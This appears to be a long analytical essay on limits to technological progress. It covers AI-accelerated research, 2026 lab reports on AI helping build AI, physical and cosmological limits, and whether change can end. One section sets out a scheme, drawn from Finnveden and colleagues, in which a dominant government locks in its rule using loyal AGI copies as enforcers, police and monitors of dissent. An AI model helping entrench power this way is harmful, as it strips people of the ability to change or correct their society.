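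Suppose that growth runs at 3 per cent a year for 200 years and AI then raises the underlying rate to 30 per cent. Someone born that year, with technology at 0.04 per cent of its ceiling, would see it pass 10 per cent at age 19 and 90 per cent at age 33. By the time they turned 50, technology would be improving by about 0.02 per cent a year, far below the 3 per cent of their grandparents' time.

### A century of progress in a decade

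The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse think AI could speed up technology about this much. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue in five steps:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.
2. AI's research effort could grow about 25-fold a year. Companies have 2.5 times as much computing power for running models each year, and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold.
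3. Within two decades, and perhaps much sooner, AI will probably contribute as much to research as all human researchers together.
4. Total research effort will then grow at close to AI's rate. Even if companies can no longer scale up training and progress in software slows, it could grow fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade.
5. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires only about a 600-fold increase.

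If the century after 1925 had gone by at that speed, people would have walked on the Moon in 1929.

The required increase is much more than tenfold because ideas get harder to find. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that research gets harder just fast enough for 4 per cent more effort each year to keep progress steady, and that researchers never duplicate each other's work. If effort then rises F-fold over ten years, at a constant percentage rate, those ten years bring

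Y = ln(1 + n(F − 1)/m) / n

years' worth of progress at the old pace, where n = ln 1.04 and m = (ln F)/10.

| Rise in research effort over ten years | Years' worth of progress |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 24 |
| 100-fold | 57 |
| 600-fold | 93 |
| 10,000-fold | 154 |
| 10-million-fold | 316 |

The results are close to those of MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect over 300 years' worth of progress from a ten-million-fold rise. The results also show strongly diminishing returns, since a 10,000-fold rise brings less than three times as much progress as a 100-fold rise.

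The calculation doesn't include a limit on how much there is to invent. If another 150 years of progress at the old pace would exhaust the important inventions, a society on the ten-million-fold path would exhaust them in about six years.

Much research depends on experiments that nobody can speed up, such as drug trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could plan experiments far better, replace some with simulations and draw more from existing data. Even allowing for a further tenfold increase in the effort required, they think a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computing could supply a century's worth even if medicine made no progress.

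That last reply is right about how fast progress would go, but not about when it would end. People could make a century's worth of progress in mathematics in ten years and still have most of medicine left to discover. The last important capabilities to arrive would probably be those that depend on slow experiments, and faster thinking would bring them forward least.

### When machines do only part of the work

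Economists have modelled what happens if slow tasks hold up the fast ones. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* explains a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones with a simplified example. In the example, technology advances in steps, and each step takes twice as much research as the one before. If the number of human inventors doubles every century, technology advances one step a century for ever.

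Suppose instead that robots do all the inventing, and that each step makes society rich enough to build ten times as many of them. Each step takes twice the work of the one before but has ten times the workforce, so it takes a fifth of the time. If the first step takes 100 years, the next three take 20 years, 4 years, and less than one year. However many steps there are, together they take no more than 125 years.

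The result is different if robots can do most research tasks but not all of them. If every task is essential and engineers each year automate 2.3 per cent of the tasks that people still do, the people freed from those tasks move to the remaining ones. Together with population growth of 0.7 per cent, this raises the labour available for each remaining task by about 3 per cent a year, so society climbs one step every 23 years. It climbs no faster when robots do 99 per cent of the tasks than when they do 1 per cent. The pace depends on how quickly engineers automate the remaining tasks, and growth starts to accelerate only when they automate the last one.

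The important assumption is that tasks cannot replace one another. If researchers can make the same discovery with fewer experiments and more analysis, automating analysis may be nearly as good as automating everything. New Things Under the Sun predicts that human tasks will remain a serious bottleneck in much of research. It also notes that if a maximum level of technology is added to the model, growth still accelerates or stays steady as before until society reaches the maximum and remains there.

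The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects to models of explosive growth, usually defined as growth of 30 per cent a year. If AI can replace all workers, output depends only on things people can accumulate, such as machines and computers. If doubling all of these more than doubles output, growth accelerates towards infinity, but if it less than doubles output, growth slows. A small change in one assumption therefore decides the outcome, and the essay argues that probably no one knows the returns to research well enough to rely on them far outside past experience.

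The essay adds that people have only so many hours to consume things, so demand could hold back output. That matters for GDP but much less for discovery, because an AI can keep doing research even if people don't want to consume more. The essay forecasts that AI will spread through the economy in a series of S-curves, which speed up growth for a time before it settles down.

### How much better AI software could get

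AI research differs from most other research because its results can improve the researcher. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how this could happen without new hardware. AI systems could find better ways to design and train AI, allowing the same chips to do the work of more or cleverer researchers, who would then find further improvements.

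Whether this loop speeds up depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research on it doubles. If that number is s, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/s − 1) times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes a year and s is 2, 40 doublings take about three and a half years. If s is 1, they take 40 years, and if s is one half, about a trillion years.

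MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even, while Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes it as more likely than not. Nobody expects the loop to accelerate for ever. A given set of chips can run only finitely many programs, and one of them must be the best, so s eventually falls below 1.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, also estimates AI's room for improvement at roughly forty doublings.

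| What improves | Room for improvement | How Forethought estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About a trillionfold | Comparison with how efficiently the human brain learns |
| Chip technology | About a millionfold | Landauer's limit, at 10 erased bits per calculation |
| Number of chips, on Earth | About 300,000-fold | 100 times AI's share of electricity, and 3,000 times the energy supply |
| Number of chips, using all the Sun's energy | About 10¹⁴-fold | A further billionfold rise in energy |

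The software figure is the least certain. A human brain does about 10²⁴ calculations while a person grows up, and Forethought guessed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If a calculation is equally useful in both, the brain learns 100,000 times more efficiently. Software could learn more efficiently still, because people spend little of their childhood studying and their brains evolved for other purposes. Allowing for that multiplies the possible gain by between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, bringing it to between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵.

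Training methods have recently become about three times more efficient each year. At that pace, a trillionfold improvement would take 25 years, and Forethought's whole range of possible limits corresponds to 19 to 31 years. Doubling the pace would halve these times. If the pace holds, the uncertainty about the limit therefore matters less than it seems, as with the atoms in the galaxy.

Reaching this ceiling would stop AI software from improving, but it would not end invention. AI systems running the best possible software might still have most of physics, medicine and engineering left to work out. They would not get better at that work unless people gave them more or better chips.

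### Chollet's case for linear progress

François Chollet, an AI researcher, expected self-improving AI to run out of improvements quickly. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he argued that science advances at a roughly constant speed even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He doubted, for example, that physicists made more progress from 1940 to 1990 than in the fifty years before. In his view, discoveries get harder to make, and this cancels out the extra people and better tools.

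He illustrated this with a simulation of a new field containing 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random value and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100 points. Researchers work one after another, and each makes the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that requires no more than 100 points of effort in total. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries are worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

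Chollet describes this as an exponential decline, but if it were, the drop from 801 to 310 would have put the third researcher at about 120. The simulation does show early researchers taking the best discoveries. It can't show how quickly real fields run out of discoveries, because Chollet, as he says, chose the size of the pool and the spread of values without data.

In his model, a self-improving AI works faster after each discovery, but each discovery is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. The values add up to a finite total, so the AI's speed levels off. Its discoveries keep shrinking in value, so its rate of progress then falls towards zero. He concedes that progress could look exponential at first if the pool of possible discoveries is large enough, so his forecast that the AI would stagnate "soon enough" requires a small pool.

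He also concedes that an AI can keep up linear progress if its computing resources grow exponentially, and can do better if they grow fast enough. This brings him closer to MacAskill and Moorhouse. A 25-fold yearly rise in research effort is far faster than anything in his historical examples. They mainly disagree about how long such a rise can last and how much there is to discover.

New fields open up new pools of discoveries, but Chollet assumed that the supply of new fields is finite too, and that important ones get harder to find in the same way. Less than two months after he published the essay, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the deep-learning boom. This doesn't refute him, because his model includes occasional breakthroughs, but it shows how hard it is for people working in a field to judge how much is left to discover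 in it.

### What the laboratories report

By late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of AI research, but the evidence was mixed on whether this had sped up progress. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The company released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the self-improvement process runs without people (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

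Both statements can be true. If each improvement takes more work than the last, a laboratory may need AI's help just to keep up its old pace, as chip makers needed 18 times as many researchers to keep up theirs. The pace may also have changed after the report, since Argon was only the first of the four models. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, and a laboratory can release models more often without improving them faster.

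METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found stronger signs of acceleration at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index of well-defined tasks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous 18 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

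Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists reasons to be cautious about the estimate. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

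Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a much larger speedup by a cruder measure. A typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the paper warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. We would expect this gap between eight times the code and twice the progress if other tasks, such as choosing and running experiments, were holding researchers back.

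Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration from continuing. This is good evidence about the next few months but little evidence about where the limits are, because growth that eventually levels off, as on a logistic curve, also shows no strongly diminishing returns early on.

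All these figures concern AI research. Even if its pace doubled and stayed there, that would fall far short of a century of progress in a decade, which requires technology as a whole to advance ten times as fast.

### Would most discoveries come afterwards?

People who expect superintelligence often assume that technology will be nearly complete soon after it arrives. One objection is that most of the thinking would happen later. If superintelligent machines worked for a century and then carried on at the same rate for 100 million years, they would do 99.9999 per cent of their thinking after the first century. If discoveries come from thinking, most of them should come after the first century too. Even if the machines' computing power stayed fixed, they could find better ways to use it.

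The conclusion depends on how much each extra bit of thinking yields. Suppose the machines try a million ideas in the first century and a trillion altogether. The next table uses the earlier pools of ideas, one with a ceiling, one with an exponential tail and one with a Pareto tail.

| Pool of ideas | Best idea after the first century | Best idea after 100 million years | Share of the final quality reached in the first century |
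|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1 | 0.999999 | Almost exactly 1 | 99.9999% |
| Exponential tail | 14.4 | 28.2 | 51% |
| Pareto tail, exponent 2 | 1,772 | 1.77 million | 0.1% |

Progress would end early for lack of things to invent only if the machines could nearly reach the limit with the thinking they do at the start, and if the remaining discoveries didn't depend on slow experiments. Otherwise, progress could end early only if the machines stopped doing research, with plenty still left to invent.

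The objection holds only if returns stay high for a very long time, as with the Pareto tail. A large amount of later thinking isn't enough, because with a ceiling it adds almost nothing. If we count every new idea, whether or not it improves on the old ones, nearly all discoveries come later in all three cases, but most of them could be close substitutes for what the machines already have.

With an exponential tail, both sides are partly right. About half of the total improvement comes after the first century, but ever more slowly. The second century improves the best idea by about 5 per cent. The last 90 million years add only 8 per cent of the final quality, so people in almost any century of that period would see no improvement.

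Settling other star systems would give the machines more computing power but would do little to change this. If computing power grew as the cube of time, the total amount of thinking would grow as its fourth power. With an exponential tail, each tenfold increase in time would then add about 9 units of quality instead of 2.3, but each gain of that size would still take ten times as long as the one before.

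## Is a state of no further change coherent?

If the quality of ideas has an exponential tail, machines that think for 100 million years will fail to improve on their best idea in nearly every century. Those centuries could still be full of events, some of new kinds. "No further change" could therefore describe any of four states.

| State | A small example |
|---|---|
| Nothing happens at all | A stopped clock |
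| Events happen, but they repeat | A working clock, whose hands return to the same position every 12 hours |
| New events happen, but no new kinds of event | Chess players playing games nobody has played before, under the same rules |
| New kinds appear, but capability no longer grows | Latin turning into French, Spanish and Italian, none of which lets people say much that Romans couldn't |

If events stop, new kinds of event stop too. Without new kinds of event, there can be no new capabilities, because using a capability for the first time is a new kind of event. Growth in capability must therefore end no later than new kinds of event do, and new kinds must end no later than events themselves. Capability has stopped growing, in this sense, if it never again passes its earlier peak, even if people lose some abilities and later recover them.

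### A year in which nothing happens

Aristotle thought that time could not pass without change. We measure time by watching something move, such as a clock hand or the Sun, so if nothing changed anywhere, it is hard to see what would make a year different from an instant. Sydney Shoemaker's *Time Without Change* (1969) challenges this view by describing an imaginary world in which people would have good evidence that a year had passed without any change.

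All the matter in this world lies in three regions, A, B and C. From time to time one region freezes for exactly a year, and people in the other regions see all movement, growth and decay in it stop. When they go in afterwards, eggs laid just before the freeze are still fresh and a newly drawn glass of beer still has its foam. The people in the frozen region notice nothing unless they were looking at another region, where saplings seem to turn into trees in an instant.

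People keep records and find that A freezes every third year, B every fourth and C every fifth. A and B therefore freeze together every twelfth year, while people in C watch. A and C freeze together every fifteenth year, and B and C every twentieth. By the same arithmetic, all three freeze every sixtieth year. Nobody can observe that freeze, but it follows from a pattern that has held whenever anyone could check it.

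No clock runs during the sixtieth year, so the records show only 59 years in each cycle. A sceptic in this world could therefore say that the cycle really is 59 years long and that all three regions skip a freeze at the end of it. Shoemaker thought the original pattern simpler, and he added a detail that would help people choose. Suppose that freezes vary in length, and that before each one the region becomes sluggish for a time that indicates how long the freeze will last. In some sixtieth year, the sluggishness might point to freezes of seven months, and any freezes longer than four months would have to overlap in all three regions. To deny that a total freeze occurred, the sceptic would have to claim that sluggishness fails to predict the length of a freeze in just those years.

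According to Morganti's *Relationism about Time and Temporal Vacua* (2016), the philosopher Ken Warmbrōd used similar reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion from Shoemaker's. Every observation in Shoemaker's imagined world comes from a time when at least one region was not frozen, so its inhabitants could infer that some region is always unfrozen. Kierland's *Time may pass even in a universe that doesn't change* gives a good reason to distrust that inference. Nobody has ever observed a time when everyone was asleep, but we shouldn't conclude that somebody is always awake.

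The main reply to Shoemaker is that it is hard to explain what could end a total freeze. Suppose the last second of the freeze contained everything needed to restart the world. The first second was exactly the same, so it would have restarted the world too, and the freeze would have lasted only a second. The argument works for any interval, however short, so there could have been no freeze at all. If nothing caused the restart, it would be a coincidence that freezes always last a year, and people would have no grounds for predicting the next one.

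Shoemaker supposed that change could resume because the world had been in the same state for a whole year. He admitted that nobody would accept such a cause in our world, but he saw no contradiction in it. He also acknowledged the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus's objection that if the mere passage of time can cause things, it may itself count as a change.

Benovsky (2012), in *The Causal Efficiency of the Passage of Time*, accepts that time alone can be a cause. He compares the frozen world with a radioactive caesium atom, which decays after a while although nothing else about it has changed. The comparison is weak because the atom's chance of decaying in the next second is the same after a year as after a minute, so its age doesn't explain the decay. Benovsky is more convincing when he points out that the thought experiment shows only that people could have a reason to believe in total freezes,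 not that they are possible. People can have good reasons to believe in something impossible, as Shoemaker acknowledged when he mentioned those who once thought that someone had squared the circle.

A permanent end to change avoids the main objection because nothing has to restart. But nobody would be around afterwards to discover that change had ended, and philosophers disagree about whether the changeless state would last any time at all. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time* contrasts Newton's view that time exists whatever happens in it with Aristotle and Leibniz's view that time consists only of relations among events. An eternity without change could follow the last event if Newton was right, but if Aristotle and Leibniz were right, time itself would probably end with that event, leaving no changeless state for the world to be in. Some followers of Leibniz disagree because they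 think time can also consist of relations among events that could have happened but didn't. Corish (2009), in *Could Time be Change?*, accuses Shoemaker of assuming Newton's view from the start by taking for granted that time passes equally in frozen and unfrozen regions.

### Why a finite system must repeat

Bostrom argues that a closed system with finitely many possible states must either settle into one of them for ever or return to states it has already been in. A memory of three bits, for example, has eight possible states. Once it has been in all eight, any further change returns it to an old one. If each state fixes the next, the memory then repeats the same sequence indefinitely. If chance plays a part, it still has to return to old states, but may do so in a different order.

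In practice this is a very weak constraint. A memory of 300 bits, which holds fewer than 40 characters of ordinary text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. At a billion steps a second, it could run for about 10⁸¹ seconds without repeating a state, which is more than 10⁶³ times the present age of the universe. Each additional bit doubles that time. But a simple counter could do this, so a lack of repetition doesn't show that anything interesting is happening.

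The system also has to be closed. A computer that receives new data from outside needn't repeat itself, however small its memory, because the data can keep changing its sequence of states. Bostrom replies that the universe as a whole is closed. He adds that even infinitely many states may not do much to prevent repetition, since only finitely many may look different to anyone. He thinks that for many practical purposes it hardly matters whether the world has returned to exactly the same state or to one that differs imperceptibly.

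It is reasonable to expect single moments to recur, but it doesn't follow that history as a whole would repeat. The digits of π use only ten symbols, yet they never settle into a repeating cycle. A world with infinitely many hidden states could likewise go through a limited set of recognisable situations in an order that never settles into a cycle. People with limited memories would eventually be unable to tell that order from a repeating one.

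Bostrom does not think history has been cyclical so far. The universe began a finite time ago, and our species has not existed nearly long enough to have gone through every situation open to it.

### Can thought outlast the stars?

A civilisation is likely to run out of usable energy long before it runs out of possible states. Energy is usable only while some things are hotter than others, or differ in some other way that can drive an engine or a living cell. Starlight can power life on a planet because the star is hot and the surrounding space is cold. Once these differences are gone, the energy still exists but can do no work.

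In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether life could continue for ever as the universe cooled. He estimated that the longest-lived stars would go cold within about 10¹⁴ years, and that most stars would drift out of their galaxies after about 10¹⁹ years. He assumed that minds depend on structure rather than on a particular material, so life could move from flesh into something that could work at very low temperatures.

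Dyson reasoned that if such a creature halves its temperature, it thinks half as fast but uses only a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy. But the maximum rate at which it can radiate waste heat falls to an eighth, while the rate at which it produces heat falls only to a quarter, so below some temperature it would overheat. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, thinking only part of the time but radiating heat all the time.

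Suppose that both its temperature and the share of time it spends awake fall in proportion to t⁻ᵖ, where t is the age of the universe. Then

total thought ∝ ∫ t⁻²ᵖ dt

total energy ∝ ∫ t⁻³ᵖ dt

Total thought grows without limit if p is at most 1/2, and total energy use stays finite if p is more than 1/3. Any value above 1/3 and up to 1/2 therefore allows endless thought on a finite supply of energy. Dyson chose 3/8, which gives the results below, where one moment of thought is roughly what a person experiences in a second.

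| Age of the universe, compared with today | Moments of thought from now until then | Share of the energy left |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ times | 10²⁰ | 10% |
| 10¹⁶ times | 10²² | 1% |
| 10²⁴ times | 10²⁴ | 0.1% |

Freeman Dyson estimated that a society as complex as humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives out in eight hours.

Endless thought would still repeat itself if memory stayed finite, and Dyson found immortality with a finite memory highly unsatisfactory. He suggested replacing digital memory with a quantity that varies smoothly, such as the angle between two stars, and measuring it ever more finely as the universe expands.

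Dyson wrote nearly two decades before astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Krauss and Starkman show in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that his scheme fails if the acceleration continues at a constant rate. Space would then keep faint radiation at about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, and nothing could stay colder without using energy for refrigeration. Once a creature had cooled to that temperature, the energy it needed for each thought would stop falling, so a finite supply of energy would allow only finitely many thoughts.

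Krauss and Starkman argue that the hibernation scheme would fail in any universe that expands for ever. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break, leaving the creature asleep for good. Spare clocks would only delay this, because a finite amount of material makes a finite number of clocks. They also consider computers that avoid Landauer's limit by never erasing anything. A civilisation with finite memory could run such a computer only by "eternal reshuffling of the same data", which they decline to call life. Avoiding the energy limit this way would therefore make events repeat.

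They put the longest possible life of a civilisation at between 10⁵⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰ years or more. About 390 bits would provide enough distinct states to avoid repetition for 10¹⁰⁰ years at a billion steps a second, so energy is a far tighter limit than the number of states. Their case is strongest for an accelerating universe, but even there they allow that someone might find a way to create new universes or send information into them. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) adds that the fate of intelligence depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, which may change over time. Life still cannot last forever in most of the possibilities the paper considers.

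### What an accelerating universe settles into

In a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, every observer is surrounded by a horizon about 18 billion light years away, and nothing beyond it can ever reach them. The region inside has a finite entropy, which measures how many arrangements its contents could have. *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (Boddy, Carroll and Pollack, 2015) puts this entropy at about 10¹²³. If the region is a closed system, it has about e to the power of 10¹²³ possible states, and Bostrom's argument applies to everything anyone could ever see.

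*Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant*, by Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind, compares such a region to a sealed box of gas. The molecules begin packed into one corner. As they spread out, they form eddies and other complicated structures, possibly even life. Eventually the gas fills the box evenly and the structures disappear. But if we wait long enough, chance movements will bring all the molecules back into the corner and the process will start again, with slightly different details. For the universe, the wait is about e to the power of 10¹²³, a number so large that it makes almost no difference whether we count in seconds or years.

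Boddy and colleagues reach a different conclusion if the full theory allows infinitely many states. Disturbances can then leave the region and never return, and what remains settles into a stationary quantum state, like an electron in the lowest energy level of an atom. The properties of such a system are the same at all times. Even a particle detector would come to equilibrium and stop changing. Their argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) notes that the argument also depends on reading a stationary state as one in which "nothing really happens at all".

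Known physics therefore seems to allow either total stillness or endless repetition, and physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity to tell which will happen. It could be neither, since *The Trouble with de Sitter Space* suggests that accelerating space may be unstable and decay before anything can recur. That decay might also end the stillness. *Entropy and initial conditions in cosmology* reports general arguments that, even if a recurrence did happen, no machine could keep working long enough to observe it.

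In either case, usable energy runs out first, and all life dies. If history then repeats, new life may appear during a recurrence, but it would remember nothing of us and would have to invent things for itself.

### New events and new kinds

People could, however, live in a world with new events but no new kinds of event. To describe a world that way, we have to decide what counts as a new kind. Shoemaker met the same problem with change, and illustrated it with "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In Shoemaker's version, something is grue if it is green before the year 2000, or blue from 2000 onwards. An emerald that stays green therefore stops being grue in 2000. If that were a real change, nothing could ever stay the same. Similarly, if "the first wedding of the year 3000" were a new kind of event, new kinds would appear for as long as there were weddings. The claim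 that no new kinds will appear means something only if we rule out labels like these, and people will disagree about less obvious cases.

For most of history, people thought they lived in a world where little or nothing would change. Bostrom quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who found hopes of dynastic triumph and fears of ruin in ancient papyri and clay tablets, but no expectation that the material lives of ordinary people would change. They were wrong. Technology was improving, but too slowly for anyone to notice without archaeological evidence.

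An end to new kinds of things would probably not last unless they kept becoming less likely to appear. If each century had a 1 per cent chance of producing a new kind, the chance of seeing none for 50,000 years would be only 0.7 per cent. But if that chance started at 1 per cent and halved every century, there would be a 98 per cent chance that nothing new ever appeared. The chance might fall that quickly if people had nearly run out of possible kinds, or if lock-in made a society ever better at suppressing new ones.

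A state with new kinds of things but no new capabilities is much easier to sustain. People at technological maturity could go on developing new languages, sports and styles of music, none of which requires a better machine. This is not contradictory, and physics allows it if the list of important capabilities is finite. It could continue until either usable energy or the possible kinds run out.

In a debate about technology, "the end of change" can sensibly mean only one of the four states, and "the end of growth in capability" would be a better name for it. People who expect a single peak in progress are usually predicting this state. Someone living in it might have no better tools than their great-grandparents had, but still hear kinds of music their great-grandparents never heard.

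## Would people and societies still change once technology had stopped?

At technological maturity, people would still have to decide what to do with their tools, and they might keep changing their minds, so social upheaval could continue forever. They could also use those tools to stop society from changing, perhaps for millions of years.

### What could still vary

In 1949 East and West Germany had the same language and much the same technology, but for the next forty years they had very different governments, economies and freedoms. Societies at technological maturity would have far more to disagree about. People could argue over questions that no discovery in physics would answer, such as who should rule, whether to cover Mercury with solar panels or keep it as a wilderness, which stars to settle, and what they owe to animals and machines.

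People can even give up a capability they already have. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman mention that Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Values have also changed a great deal. Reducing Suffering's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* suggests that medieval peasants might be horrified by modern attitudes to sex, religion and equality. Some of these changes came from new technology, and changes with that cause would stop when invention did. The table combines the causes of change that Finnveden and colleagues list with similar ones from Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”*.

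| Cause of change | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | Technological maturity |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | Very long lives, or rule by AI |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup | Loyal AI in the army and police |
| Natural disasters | Drought ruins a harvest | Better forecasts and large reserves |
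| Attack from outside | Spain conquered the Aztecs | A world government, or territory that is easy to defend |

Technological maturity by itself removes only one cause of social change, the shocks from new inventions. It gives people the means to remove the other causes, but that happens only if someone wants to remove them and overcomes any opposition.

Longer lives alone might make little difference. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, evidently because most lose power in other ways first.

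### How people could fix a society in place

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would make lock-in possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. A government that already dominated the world could proceed as follows:

1. Build an AGI that understands a constitution and wants to enforce it. Officials could ask it about cases that nobody foresaw, which they can't do with a document.
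2. Store copies of it in many distant places, and compare them regularly to correct errors.
3. When a hard case comes up, start a fresh copy of the original and let it check the AIs that have been working and learning since.
4. Use loyal AIs as soldiers, police and engineers, and watch anyone who might build powerful weapons or leave to found a rival society.

The copying is the easiest part. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong by the end of a year, when a computer resets every copy to match the majority. With 21 copies, the chance that most are wrong is about 3 in 10¹⁷. With 41 copies, a mind of 10¹⁵ bits could expect to last over 10¹⁵ years before a single bit changed for good. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the copies have to be far enough apart that one meteor could not destroy them all.

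Perfect copying preserves what is in the original mind, but an AI has to learn as it works, and learning might change its values. Using fresh copies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because they also have to learn about a changed world before they can judge it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving several copies different summaries of the same case and comparing their verdicts. A government that still feared drift could ban new philosophy and, in the extreme case, new technology. Lock-in could therefore end invention long before people ran out of things to invent.

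They argue about what is feasible and say much less about how likely it is. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could stagnate completely. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens, but they admit they can't rule out every source of drift.

William MacAskill describes other ways societies might stop changing in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), some of which don't require a dictator. Parents and companies might design children and AIs to share the values of the day. People might alter their own brains so that they could never doubt their religion or party. Rival countries could build AIs to enforce a treaty between them. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely.

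MacAskill adds that a government could start without the technology for permanent rule. If it were secure for a term of 10 years, it could use that time to secure a term of 20, then one of 40, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". This works only if the risk of losing power falls quickly enough from one term to the next. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per term, the government has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms, or about 10,000 years, and a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty, or about 10 million years. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each term, there is an 81 per cent chance that the government never falls.

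A society could also get stuck without anyone planning it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which institutions influence users, users influence AI, and AI influences institutions. In the model, values can converge on a consensus that is worse for most or all groups, and the loop slows further change. This trap is possible under the model's assumptions, but the model doesn't measure how strongly real AI systems make people's values converge.

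Daily life could also keep changing after lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of society is locked in once far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. A constitution that guaranteed elections for ever would fix one feature so that others could keep changing.

### Competition, distance and drift

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson objects that immortality does not produce stable values. Cities, firms and nations can outlive any person, yet what they value often changes greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but in practice it decays as people modify it. He thinks values could be locked in only if one power with unusually stable values took over the world, and he doubts that any AI will gain abilities fast enough to do that. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

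Hanson's examples weaken the argument that anything long-lived will have stable values. They are weaker evidence against the scheme above, because no firm or city has been able to restart its founders and ask them whether it has strayed from their values. His doubt about a takeover is harder to answer, because Finnveden and colleagues assume that the government is already dominant.

Karnofsky also thinks competition is the cause of change that technology is least likely to remove. It might still end if the first country to automate research got centuries ahead of the others, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements proved easy to defend. Even if competition continued, the most aggressive and hard-working beings might always win, and the galaxy might fill with beings that did little except strive for resources. There would then be plenty of wars and new rulers,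 but what these beings cared about would hardly vary.

Distance makes central control harder. A colony at the edge of the galaxy would wait about 100,000 years for an answer from the centre, and it might have changed a lot by then. Finnveden and colleagues reply that each expedition could carry an exact copy of the original values, along with rules for settling any differences when colonies meet again. This would work only if the copies didn't drift, so distance makes any failure in the third step of the scheme much harder to correct. Distance could also protect a locked-in society. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach, and a power that controlled those few dozen would never meet an outside rival.

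Finnveden and colleagues give another reason to expect lock-in eventually. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will almost certainly enter one in the end. But if locked-in states merely last a long time, societies could keep moving in and out of them. The argument therefore supports permanent lock-in only if perfectly stable states exist, which Hanson disputes.

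### The last form of government

The best-known claim that societies have finished developing has little to do with technology. *Have we reached the end of history?*, by the political scientist Fukuyama (1989), suggested that people might be witnessing "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution", with Western liberal democracy as the final form of government. Fukuyama expected wars and elections to continue, but meant that no better political system remained to be found. His claim is closer to running out of inventions than to lock-in, because a country could still choose a worse system, just as it could give up guns.

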